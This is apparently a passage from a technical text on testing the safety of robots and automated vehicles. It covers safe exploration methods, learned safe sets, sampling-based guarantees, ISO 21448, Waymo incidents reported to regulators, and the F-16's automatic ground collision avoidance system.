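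Testers can partly guard against this by also watching a few runs from the middle of each cluster, away from the boundaries. These runs would show that the vehicle always goes too close to the divers, provided that the divers are in the simulation. Testers can also rank runs by each continuous measure and watch the lowest few, which finds the closest approaches without a pass mark. A person still has to judge whether 2 metres is too close, but judging this for a particular vehicle at a particular speed is usually easier than setting a limit for every situation in advance.

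## When the safe region has to be learned from data

Suppose a legged robot has to carry a full bowl of soup across a room. Failure is clearly defined as soup going over the rim, but nobody knows how fast the robot can walk before that happens. That speed depends on how the robot's steps shake the bowl and how the soup sloshes in response, and no one has equations for the combination. The tester therefore has to find the safe speeds by experiment.

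Without those equations, the tester has no simulator to trust and has to experiment on the real robot. Spilled soup only makes a mess, but a fall may break the robot. The straddle rule described earlier is unsuitable here because it places tests close to the edge of the safe region, on both sides. The tester needs a method that approaches the edge from the safe side and stops before crossing it.

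### Expanding from settings known to be safe

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method designed to find the best setting without trying any whose result falls below a safety threshold. One application in the paper was choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting causes pain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to the flight controllers of small drones.

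The tester supplies a safety threshold h, at least one setting that is already known to be safe, and a limit on how steeply the result can change between settings. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, L. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the trials so far, which gives every setting a lower and an upper bound on its result.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if some setting already in it has a high enough lower bound. The lower bound, minus L times the distance between the two settings, must be at least h.
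3. Within the safe set, find the settings whose trial might enlarge the set and those that might give the best result.
4. Of these, try the one with the widest range between its bounds.

A tester looking for the edge of the safe region needs only the trials that might enlarge the set.

In the soup example, the setting is the walking speed, and the result is the margin, the smallest distance between the soup and the rim during a walk. The threshold is zero. Suppose each reading is accurate to 1 millimetre, so the lower bound on the margin at a tested speed is the reading minus 1 millimetre. The engineers know that 0.2 metres per second is safe, and they assume that the margin changes by at most 4 millimetres for each 0.1 metres per second. They don't know that it falls at only half that rate, or that the soup spills above 0.85 metres per second.

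| Trial | Speed | Reading | Lower bound | Safe set now extends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m/s | 13 mm | 12 mm | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 | 0.5 m/s | 7 mm | 6 mm | 0.65 m/s |
| 3 | 0.65 m/s | 4 mm | 3 mm | 0.725 m/s |
| 4 | 0.725 m/s | 2.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 0.7625 m/s |

After the first trial, for example, a lower bound of 12 millimetres allows a step of 12/40, or 0.3 metres per second. Each later trial closes half the remaining gap to 0.8 metres per second, so the robot approaches that speed but never exceeds it. Measurement error prevents the robot from reaching the last 0.05 metres per second before the real edge.

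SafeOpt can also miss whole safe regions. The soup might spill between 0.85 and 1.1 metres per second, because the robot's steps match the rhythm of the sloshing, and settle again at higher speeds. SafeOpt would not find those higher speeds, because it would have to test unsafe ones to reach them. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best setting that is safely reachable from the starting point.

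### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The robot now carries a wider bowl, which behaves like the old one at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. Above that speed, the soup begins to slosh in time with the robot's steps, and the margin falls by 100 millimetres for each additional metre per second.

The first two trials give the same readings as before, 13 and 7 millimetres, and SafeOpt again adds every speed up to 0.65 metres per second to its safe set. At that speed the margin is −8 millimetres, and the soup spills. No one could have predicted the spill from the two readings, because the slope between them is 20 millimetres for each metre per second, well within the assumed limit of 40.

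With L set to 100, the robot would have tried speeds of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.49 and 0.55 metres per second and stopped at 0.56, just short of the edge at 0.57. But if the bowl turns out to be the harmless one, the same setting would require 16 further trials after the first, instead of 5, to get within 0.02 metres per second of the limit of 0.8.

The full method guarantees that, with a probability the tester chooses, every trial will be safe. The proof relies on a second assumption, which is harder to check. It requires an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that the Gaussian process can describe. The norm is a single number that increases with the height and sharpness of a function's bumps. The larger the norm could be, the wider the bounds around each prediction have to be.

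Trials can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because a narrow dip between two tested speeds raises the norm without changing either reading. Assuming too low a norm can therefore lead to unsafe trials, and assuming one that is too high makes the method overcautious, as *PACSBO* (2024) points out.

Even with the right norm, the original formula is hard to use. Suppose ten trials lie too far apart to inform each other, the measurement noise is a tenth of the model's initial uncertainty, and the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe trial. The formula in the 2015 paper then places the bounds about 1,000 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so the safe set would hardly grow. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) sets out a newer formula, which reduces the number of standard deviations to about 7 plus the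 assumed norm.

Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every implementation had replaced the original formula with a rule of thumb and so lost the guarantee. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a norm bound. In numerical experiments, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations.

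One response is to estimate the norm from the trials. *PACSBO* does this, but it still assumes that the function belongs to the family the tester chose. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm, not just for the estimate.

LoSBO, an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, bases its safety argument on the Lipschitz constant L instead of the norm, as the soup calculation did. This is an improvement because L has a physical meaning, here millimetres of margin for each metre per second, so an engineer can argue about whether 40 is plausible. But the assumed value of L still needs support from outside the trials, because with the wide bowl, an estimate from the first two readings would have been 20, a fifth of the true value.

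### Replacing the grid with a neural network

SafeOpt chooses settings for a whole run, but a controller that acts during the run needs to know which states are safe. Reachability analysis gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest margin the system will have from then on. Calculating V on a grid becomes impractical beyond a few variables, and a state can have many. A neural network can replace the grid, taking a state as input and returning an estimate of V.

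The network needs examples to learn from, and simulating every example to the end would be slow. For a system with a fixed controller, a shortcut is available:

V(x) = the smaller of (the smallest margin during the next τ seconds) and V(the state after τ seconds)

A short simulation is enough if the network supplies the last term. Suppose τ is one second. If a car will hit a wall within a second, the simulation includes the crash and shows a negative margin directly. If the car is two seconds from the wall, the simulation ends before the crash, but in a state that the network has already learned to rate as negative. Repeated training extends the negative ratings to earlier states.

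If the network wrongly rates one state as safe, the error may spread in the same way to every state that leads to it.

In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) train a network this way for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Their network has fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while a grid over six variables would need a trillion points, as calculated earlier. DeepReach, an earlier method they cite, penalises the network wherever its output violates the reachability equation, instead of using simulations.

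However, a network can be accurate on average and still be wrong in places, and errors do the most harm near the edge of the safe region. An error of half a metre doesn't matter for a car with 20 metres to spare, but it can make an unsafe margin of −0.3 metres look like a safe 0.2 metres.

### Learned barrier functions

To use a control barrier function, described earlier, an engineer must find a suitable function h. A neural network can be trained to serve as h, but training usually only penalizes sampled states that violate the barrier condition. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, point out that this makes the condition soft. It may fail at states that were never sampled in training, and one such state can be enough to let the system leave the safe region.

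Their own method closes the gaps between samples. It divides the state space into triangles whose corners are the sampled states and makes h a flat surface over each triangle. At each corner, the data include the state that followed one time step later. The method requires h at that next state to beat the barrier condition by more than

b × L × c

where b limits the slope of h, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system's dynamics and c limits the size of the triangle, measured over both states and control inputs. The extra amount covers the most that anything could change between the corners, so the guarantee holds for every state in the triangle.

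With b = 1, L = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the extra amount is 0.15. If no function can meet this requirement, the tester can halve the side lengths of the triangles. This takes about four times as many samples in a system with two variables and 64 times as many in a system with six. Strong and colleagues demonstrate the method on two-variable systems. The guarantee also requires a correct L, so a hidden steep region would invalidate it, as with the wide bowl.

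### Safety filters that work from camera images

For many household tasks, nobody can list the state variables. Whether a robot will spill a bag of sweets depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie, which the robot can observe only through a camera. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, too many to treat as a state.

A neural network called the encoder compresses each image into a learned representation of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A second network learns from recorded robot movements how these numbers change with each action. People label some images as failures, such as those showing sweets on the table, and a classifier learns to recognise failure from the compressed numbers. Engineers can then calculate an approximate safe set for the compressed state by training on futures the second network predicts.

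On the robot, the result works as a filter that can override the main controller, like the supervisor built from a control barrier function. Unlike that supervisor, it evaluates each proposed action by predicting the compressed state that would follow. If that state is too close to the edge of the learned set, the filter substitutes a safer action, such as holding the bag still.

The filter can't account for anything the encoder leaves out. Suppose a full mug and a half-full one look the same from the side. The encoder gives both the same numbers, so the filter has to treat them alike. It will either spill from the full mug or be needlessly slow with the half-full one. Training the filter more can't help, because the encoder has already discarded the information. A tester can check for this by preparing pairs of situations that look similar but end differently, and seeing whether the encoder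 gives them different numbers.

The predicted futures need to be checked separately. If nobody recorded a bag tearing, the second network may predict that a torn bag behaves like an intact one, and the filter will use that prediction to evaluate the robot's actions. Tests of the filter should therefore use the real robot, or at least a simulator that shares none of the filter's networks.

### What 3,000 runs without a failure establish

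A tester can check a learned safe set by drawing starting states from it at random and running the system from each one. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for 300 test cases, but with a stricter limit. If one starting state in a thousand failed, the chance that 3,000 independent runs would all succeed is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. So 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one starting state in a thousand fails. If one run fails, supporting the same claim takes about 4,750 runs in total. The tester has to set the number of runs and the allowed failures beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

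Statisticians call this kind of claim "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the one in a thousand that may fail, and "probably" to the 5 per cent chance that the sample was misleading.

The test runs must be separate from the data used to learn the safe set. If a tester fits a barrier function to samples and then tests it on the same samples, the function may have adapted to them. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that accounts for this in some kinds of fitting. With 20 adjustable coefficients, the formula requires about 46,000 samples to support the same claim as 3,000 fresh ones. The samples must also be independent, so 3,000 moments from one long drive do not count as 3,000 runs.

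The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to the distribution from which the tester drew the states. Wu and colleagues draw them evenly over the safe set, reasoning that this gives every state equal importance when nothing else is known. They also define safety over a single time step, claiming with a stated confidence that, for at least a stated share of the states, the system has at least a stated probability of still being in the set after that step.

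Small risks per step add up. At ten steps a second, a system with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying in the set at each step has only about a 55 per cent chance of staying there for a full minute. Wu and colleagues intend their guarantee for repeated use while the system runs, and they acknowledge that it does not cover every possible trajectory.

Whether a state is safe does not depend on how often the system visits it, so they argue that an even distribution remains a valid yardstick even if the system visits some states more than others. But the risk in use does depend on how often the system visits each state, because a controller that often steers it into the small share of unsafe states will fail often.

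Those bad states are most likely to lie in a thin strip at the edge of the set. Suppose a learned set for the closing-car example contains all starting gaps from 40 to 140 metres, and the car fails in the lowest 10 centimetres of that range. That strip is a thousandth of the set, so an average of three in 3,000 random runs would start there, and there is a 5 per cent chance that none would. Yet a safety filter that intervenes only at the edge of the set lets the controller bring the car to that strip repeatedly.

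Sampling the strip separately solves this problem. If the tester draws another 3,000 gaps from the metre next to the edge and sees no failure, the failing part of that metre is probably less than a millimetre wide. The tester can also draw states from recordings of the system at work, so that the result reflects the risk in use as long as the work stays the same.

### A million samples that still missed something

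Malik and colleagues tried such checks, only in simulation, on controllers that bring a vehicle onto a path and keep it there. A wheeled robot followed a circle and a sine wave, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane followed a circle. The controller's formulas break down when the robot's speed or the quadrotor's thrust is zero, so the controller may fail on the way to the path if the vehicle starts far from it.

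The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the vehicle reaches the path without meeting such a breakdown or exceeding its other limits. Malik and colleagues estimated it in two layers. They verified a small inner layer with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers and so covers every state in a cell at once. The outer layer comes from a neural network that assigns each state a value, which should fall as the vehicle approaches the path. A counterexample is a state from which the value does not fall within a set time or the vehicle exceeds a limit first. They set the edge of the outer layer at the lowest value for which sampling found a counterexample.

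Four networks were trained for each of the three tasks. Before the final test, each network had already been through several rounds of sampling and further training on the counterexamples found. The final test drew a million new samples and still found counterexamples in seven of the twelve runs, so the edge of the safe region had to be moved inwards.

Malik and colleagues then ran a more direct check. They drew another million samples for each task and simulated every sample that lay in any of the four estimates until the vehicle reached the verified inner layer or failed.

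| | Circle | Sine wave | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the region in the verified inner layer | 6.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Share in the whole estimate, on average | 72.0% | 83.4% | 19.1% |
| Runs in which the final test found counterexamples | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Samples in the direct check that lay in an estimate | 641,790 | 815,296 | 135,702 |
| Of these, unsafe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each unsafe state proves that the final test missed at least one counterexample, despite its million samples. Three failures in about 1.6 million is still a very low rate, and for each task, the unsafe states in the estimate take up at most 17 millionths of the sampled space, with extremely high confidence.

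That figure again depends on which states are counted, because the sampled space includes many outside the estimate. For the quadrotor, the four estimates together fill only about 14 per cent of the sampled space, so a limit of one state in 59,000 over the whole space is one in 8,000 within them.

Malik and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on a low count of counterexamples. The value might fail to fall only in one tiny region that most routes to the path pass through. Nearly every sampled state would then pass the test, but most of the vehicles could still fail later in the run. The direct check, which simulates the whole approach, is therefore stronger evidence.

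The estimate covers only about a fifth of the states from which the quadrotor would have reached its path. That is an improvement on two earlier neural methods that the researchers compared, which covered none of them. But in limit-testing, a tester who started runs only inside the estimate would seldom come near the quadrotor's real limits.

### Sampling for a decision

A tester may not need to map the whole edge of the safe region. An operator deciding whether to use a controller cares most about the parts of the edge that the system is likely to reach. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account when choosing tests. Its method evaluates policies for industrial plants, meaning controllers that a program has learned by trial and error, while varying conditions such as sensor noise, delays and drift.

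The operator first writes a "contract", a probability distribution of the conditions that the policy will have to handle. A Gaussian process then predicts a score μ for each condition, with uncertainty σ, and the policy fails wherever its score is below a threshold h. The next test is the condition with the highest value of

−|μ − h| + βσ + γw

The first two terms are the straddle rule with β set to 2. The new term, w, is how likely the condition is under the contract compared with an even distribution, and can be at most 5. Its weight γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 as the search goes on. Here are some invented candidates at the start of a search:

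| Candidate | Distance from threshold | Uncertainty | w | Straddle part | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: at the edge, rare | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B: near the edge, common | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| C: far from the edge, very common | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3.0 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The straddle rule would pick A. Adding w moves B ahead of A, as intended, because B matters more to the operator. But the full rule picks C, even though the model already predicts the result there with near certainty. The relevance term can grow to 10, while the uncertainty term cannot exceed 2, so the published rule can waste runs on common conditions where the result is already clear. Multiplying by w instead of adding it would be one way to avoid this.

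In the experiments, the weighting still helped. Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a paper mill and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. They measured the "false-go" rate, the share of approved policies that turn out to be unsafe, and adjusted every method so that it reached a decision on 85 per cent of the policies:

| Way of choosing tests | False-go rate | Simulation runs |
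|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.8% | 152 |
| Straddle rule | 7.2% | 185 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 8.8% | 280 |
| Group of neural networks | 8.2% | 320 |

The paper's main claim, that the method needs about half as many runs, holds for the comparisons in the last two rows, but the method needs 18 per cent fewer runs than the straddle rule. At its normal setting, the method had a false-go rate of 4.4 per cent and reached a decision on 88.6 per cent of policies. Without the contract weighting, the false-go rate rose to 8.2 per cent.

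A neural network predicts each policy's risk from a summary of its test runs, and Jang and colleagues add a correction calculated from 500 other policies whose safety they had assessed separately. They approve a policy if the corrected risk is at most 5 per cent and reject it if the uncorrected risk is higher than that. Otherwise, the method abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant. The method guarantees at most a 10 per cent chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved, provided that the policy comes from the same source as the 500. The 10 per cent limit applies to all policies, not only approved ones, so if the method approves half of them, a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

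The published formula for the correction may also be incomplete. It assigns 0 to each safe policy among the 500 and 1 minus the predicted risk to each unsafe one, then takes the 451st smallest of these numbers as the correction. If fewer than 50 policies are unsafe, the correction is zero and the method never abstains. If 50 or more are unsafe with a predicted risk below 95 per cent, the correction exceeds 5 per cent and the method approves nothing. Yet the method abstained on 11.4 per cent of policies, so either the experiments fell into the narrow range between these cases or the formula omits a detail.

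The results also depend on how well the contract describes the plant. The false-go rate rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10 per cent, and to 19.4 per cent when they differed by 30 per cent. Regular recalibration with recent data reduced the 19.4 per cent rate to 9.2 per cent, still about twice the original. Jang and colleagues did all of this in simulation, and they recommend running an approved policy alongside the existing controller before giving the policy control of a plant.

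## Conditions missing from the test plan

Jang and colleagues could measure how much riskier an approved policy became as conditions drifted from the operator's contract, because the contract listed those conditions. If nobody has listed a condition, the tests won't vary it, and searching over the other parameters can't show that it matters.

Suppose an automated car comes upon a stationary car in its lane. It takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The test plan has two parameters: the car's speed, from 10 to 20 metres per second, and the distance at which the stationary car comes into view, from 40 to 60 metres. The table gives the distance left when the car has stopped, in metres, on the dry road of the test plan and on an imagined wet road that allows braking of only 4 metres per second squared:

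| Speed | Comes into view at 40 m | At 50 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | dry 28.8, wet 22.5 | dry 38.8, wet 32.5 | dry 48.8, wet 42.5 |
| 15 m/s | dry 18.4, wet 4.4 | dry 28.4, wet 14.4 | dry 38.4, wet 24.4 |
| 20 m/s | dry 5.0, wet −20.0 | dry 15.0, wet −10.0 | dry 25.0, wet 0.0 |

On the dry road, a worst-case search ends at a speed of 20 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres, where the car stops with 5 metres to spare. A surrogate model correctly predicts that the car will pass at every speed and distance in the range, and the car passes all 300 random tests. On the wet road, it crashes in about a fifth of the same range.

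Whoever built the simulator set the missing parameter, grip, to a constant value, and nobody changed it. Testers can find some missing parameters by listing the simulator's constants and checking which vary within the ODD. This doesn't reveal things the simulator lacks altogether, such as the ladder sticking out behind the slower car in the earlier example.

Testing a new condition in only one ordinary case can miss its effect. At 15 metres per second the car passes on the wet road at all three distances, so a tester who checked only that speed would conclude that rain is harmless. The tester has to repeat the search with grip as a third parameter.

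### The four areas of ISO 21448

In the wet-road crash, the brakes, sensors and software all work as designed, but the design is inadequate for the conditions. The standard for such cases is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency may be in the specification, if nobody wrote down how the car should behave in rain, or in the performance, if spray blocks the camera's view. Engineers call the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency, here the rain, a triggering condition.

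The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The dry road, at every speed and distance in the plan | The wet road, once somebody has tried it |
| Unknown | An untried condition that makes no difference, such as a new colour of road marking | The wet road, before anybody has tried it |

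Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or excluding the condition from the ODD. For unknown hazards, the ISO standard has a more modest aim, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as evidence that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe scenarios is sufficiently low. The work continues after release, and the standard has a clause on what developers should observe while the vehicles are in use.

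A scenario's place in the table also depends on the software. An update can make a scenario hazardous even if the developers had good reason to call it safe before and nothing on the road has changed.

### Looking for conditions nobody has listed

Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a thesis written with Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) has experts model a scenario, identify the manoeuvres that would be hazardous in it, and then look for conditions that could cause each one. For the stationary car, one hazardous manoeuvre is braking too weakly, which could be caused by rain, wet leaves or worn tyres. Another is braking too late, which could be caused by low sun or spray.

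Zhu distinguishes the presence or absence of something, how it behaves, and how several things interact. Interactions are easy to overlook. For example, a parked van and a child on the pavement are both ordinary, but the van is a hazard if it hides the child.

Experts can list only the conditions they can imagine, so developers also examine what has already happened. Zhu's other method automatically reconstructs scenarios from disengagements, the moments in test drives when the automated system stopped driving. It uses the car's own record of the objects around it, which contains errors, so the method also corrects inaccurately recorded objects, removes false ones and restores those the car missed. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that scenarios taken from driving data are realistic but limited to what the data contains.

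Testers can explore conditions at random without a theory of what might go wrong. Suppose a simulator has 20 conditions that can be on or off, such as rain, glare or a missing lane marking, which gives more than a million combinations. But if each test sets all 20 at random, 40 tests have about a 99 per cent chance of including all four on/off combinations of every pair. A small number of tests can therefore find two conditions that are dangerous together, but they may miss a pair that is dangerous only at high speed if they included it only at low speed. Random tests in a simulator can vary only the conditions it contains. Driving in new places is slower, but it can reveal a condition that nobody had identified.

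### Counting what is still unknown

The overlap between two independent searches gives an estimate of how many hazardous conditions both missed. Suppose two teams of experts list hazardous conditions separately. The first lists 40, the second lists 30, and 20 conditions are on both lists. The second team found half of the conditions on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the hazardous conditions, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are missing from both.

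The estimate of 10 missing conditions assumes that a condition one team finds hard to think of is no harder than average for the other. Two teams with the same training will usually overlook the same conditions, so the true number is probably higher.

For events on the road, developers can use the rate of new surprises. Suppose a fleet records 400 surprises in a million kilometres, and engineers sort them into 60 kinds, 20 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

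chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total number of surprises

If a fleet has had 400 surprises in a million kilometres, and 20 kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 20/400, or 5 per cent. The fleet has a surprise every 2,500 kilometres, so it should meet a new kind about every 50,000. If after another million kilometres the total is 800 surprises and only 12 kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent and the distance rises to about 167,000 kilometres, which would mean new kinds are becoming rarer, at least for that fleet on those roads.

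The estimate assumes that surprises occur independently and that the mix of surprises stays the same. A blackout that stops hundreds of cars is one event, and counting it as hundreds would make new kinds of surprises look rarer than they are. A new city, a first winter or a software release changes the mix, so the old counts no longer apply.

An estimate of how often a fleet meets new kinds of event includes only the events that someone notices, and a car that does something illegal and drives on smoothly may record nothing unusual. The estimate also depends on how events are sorted. Under a broad category such as "traffic light not working", a city-wide power failure does not count as a new kind of event. Nor does the estimate measure harm, so a fleet could meet a new kind of event only once in ten million kilometres and still be unsafe if that event kills somebody.

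### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

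City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand and an ambulance that lost 40 minutes. (It also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the count of stoppages, and one car can stop more than once.)

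The condition that mattered was how many cars asked for help at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars get an answer quickly. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

A simulation of one car at one dark junction can't reproduce this, however many speeds and gaps it covers, because it doesn't model the employees' time. The system under test has to include the remote staff and the rest of the fleet. Waymo has not published its test plan, so outsiders can't tell whether it had simulated an outage of this size. Waymo says that it set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

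Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the same outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, so it may have weakened the link to the remote staff when the cars needed it most. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

Waymo afterwards gave its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. By March 2026 it could alert the fleet to an outage, and the cars no longer had to contact remote staff at these junctions. This removes the backlog of requests to staff, but it also removes a human check.

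After Waymo's San Francisco outage, Philip Koopman, whose work on braking limits appeared earlier, argued that regulators should ask for proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Developers can likewise use one surprise to look for related ones. The next surprise came on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars were part of the gridlock around San Francisco's holiday celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide rules on major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

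### The stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

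The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that release, but not before, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off to clear the road because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

Here the software prioritized getting out of the way over staying put, in a situation where the law requires the opposite. The error came late in the encounter, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. A score based on the distance to the nearest child would also have indicated a pass if no child was close.

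Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for school buses.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). To a bystander, this would have looked like the earlier violations, but the cause was the employee's wrong answer, which the new software priority could not correct.

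In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Noticing that the vehicle has left its ODD

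Since no test plan is complete, a vehicle also needs protection while it is operating. The most direct protection is to check whether it is still in the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD). Each entry in the ODD needs a measurement, a limit and a response, and the response has to begin before the vehicle reaches the limit because it takes time to carry out.

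Suppose a self-driving car can handle rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour. Its rain sensor may read 0.5 too low. The car may also need three minutes to find a safe place to stop, and the rainfall rate can rise by 0.2 each minute, or 0.6 in that time. The car therefore has to start looking for a place when the sensor reads 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.6, or 1.4. On many days the rain will get no heavier, and the stop will have been unnecessary.

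A vehicle that detects a hazard must also respond correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions for all 3,791 vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This protects a car even if it misjudges the water, as long as the forecast and the map are right.

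Stopping is not always a safe response either, as the ambulance crew in San Francisco found.

### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance protects against failures of the main controller. A monitor watches the vehicle, and if the main controller is about to put it in a state it can't recover from, a simpler controller takes over. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which is much easier than verifying a neural network. Supervisors built from control barrier functions work on the same principle.

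The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, with a backup that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop. But if the check and the switch take 0.3 seconds, and the main controller may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, the car covers 6.1 metres, reaches 20.6 metres per second, and then needs another 26.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to intervene 32.6 metres from the obstacle. If it intervenes much earlier, it will override a main controller that was about to brake by itself.

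The US Air Force had to make this trade-off for the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes how the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, if a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, puts it into a 5 g climb and returns control to the pilot.

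Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in descending order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This is because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and are likely to switch off a system that keeps pulling them out of low passes.

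Simplified physics shows how little room this leaves. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second. If it takes one second to roll upright and begin the climb, it loses 68 metres of height in that second and about another 62 while pulling out, so it needs about 130 metres. Suppose also that a skilled pilot would pull up at 150 metres, and that the system may overestimate the aircraft's height by 25 metres:

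| System takes over at a measured height of | If the height is accurate | If the true height is 25 m less | Skilled pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | just recovers | 25 m too late | undisturbed |
| 145 m | 15 m to spare | 10 m too late | undisturbed |
| 180 m | 50 m to spare | 25 m to spare | overridden needlessly |

With that error, no takeover height avoids both mistakes. The F-16's priorities favour 145 metres over 180, and so accept some crashes that an earlier takeover would have prevented. Measuring height more accurately would remove the conflict, so it may help more than choosing a better threshold.

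The developers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system flew low to look for unwarranted takeovers and flew typical accident profiles to check that the system would prevent a crash. The tests included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That is strong evidence that late takeovers can work, though the laboratory is describing its own technology and gives no count of needless takeovers.

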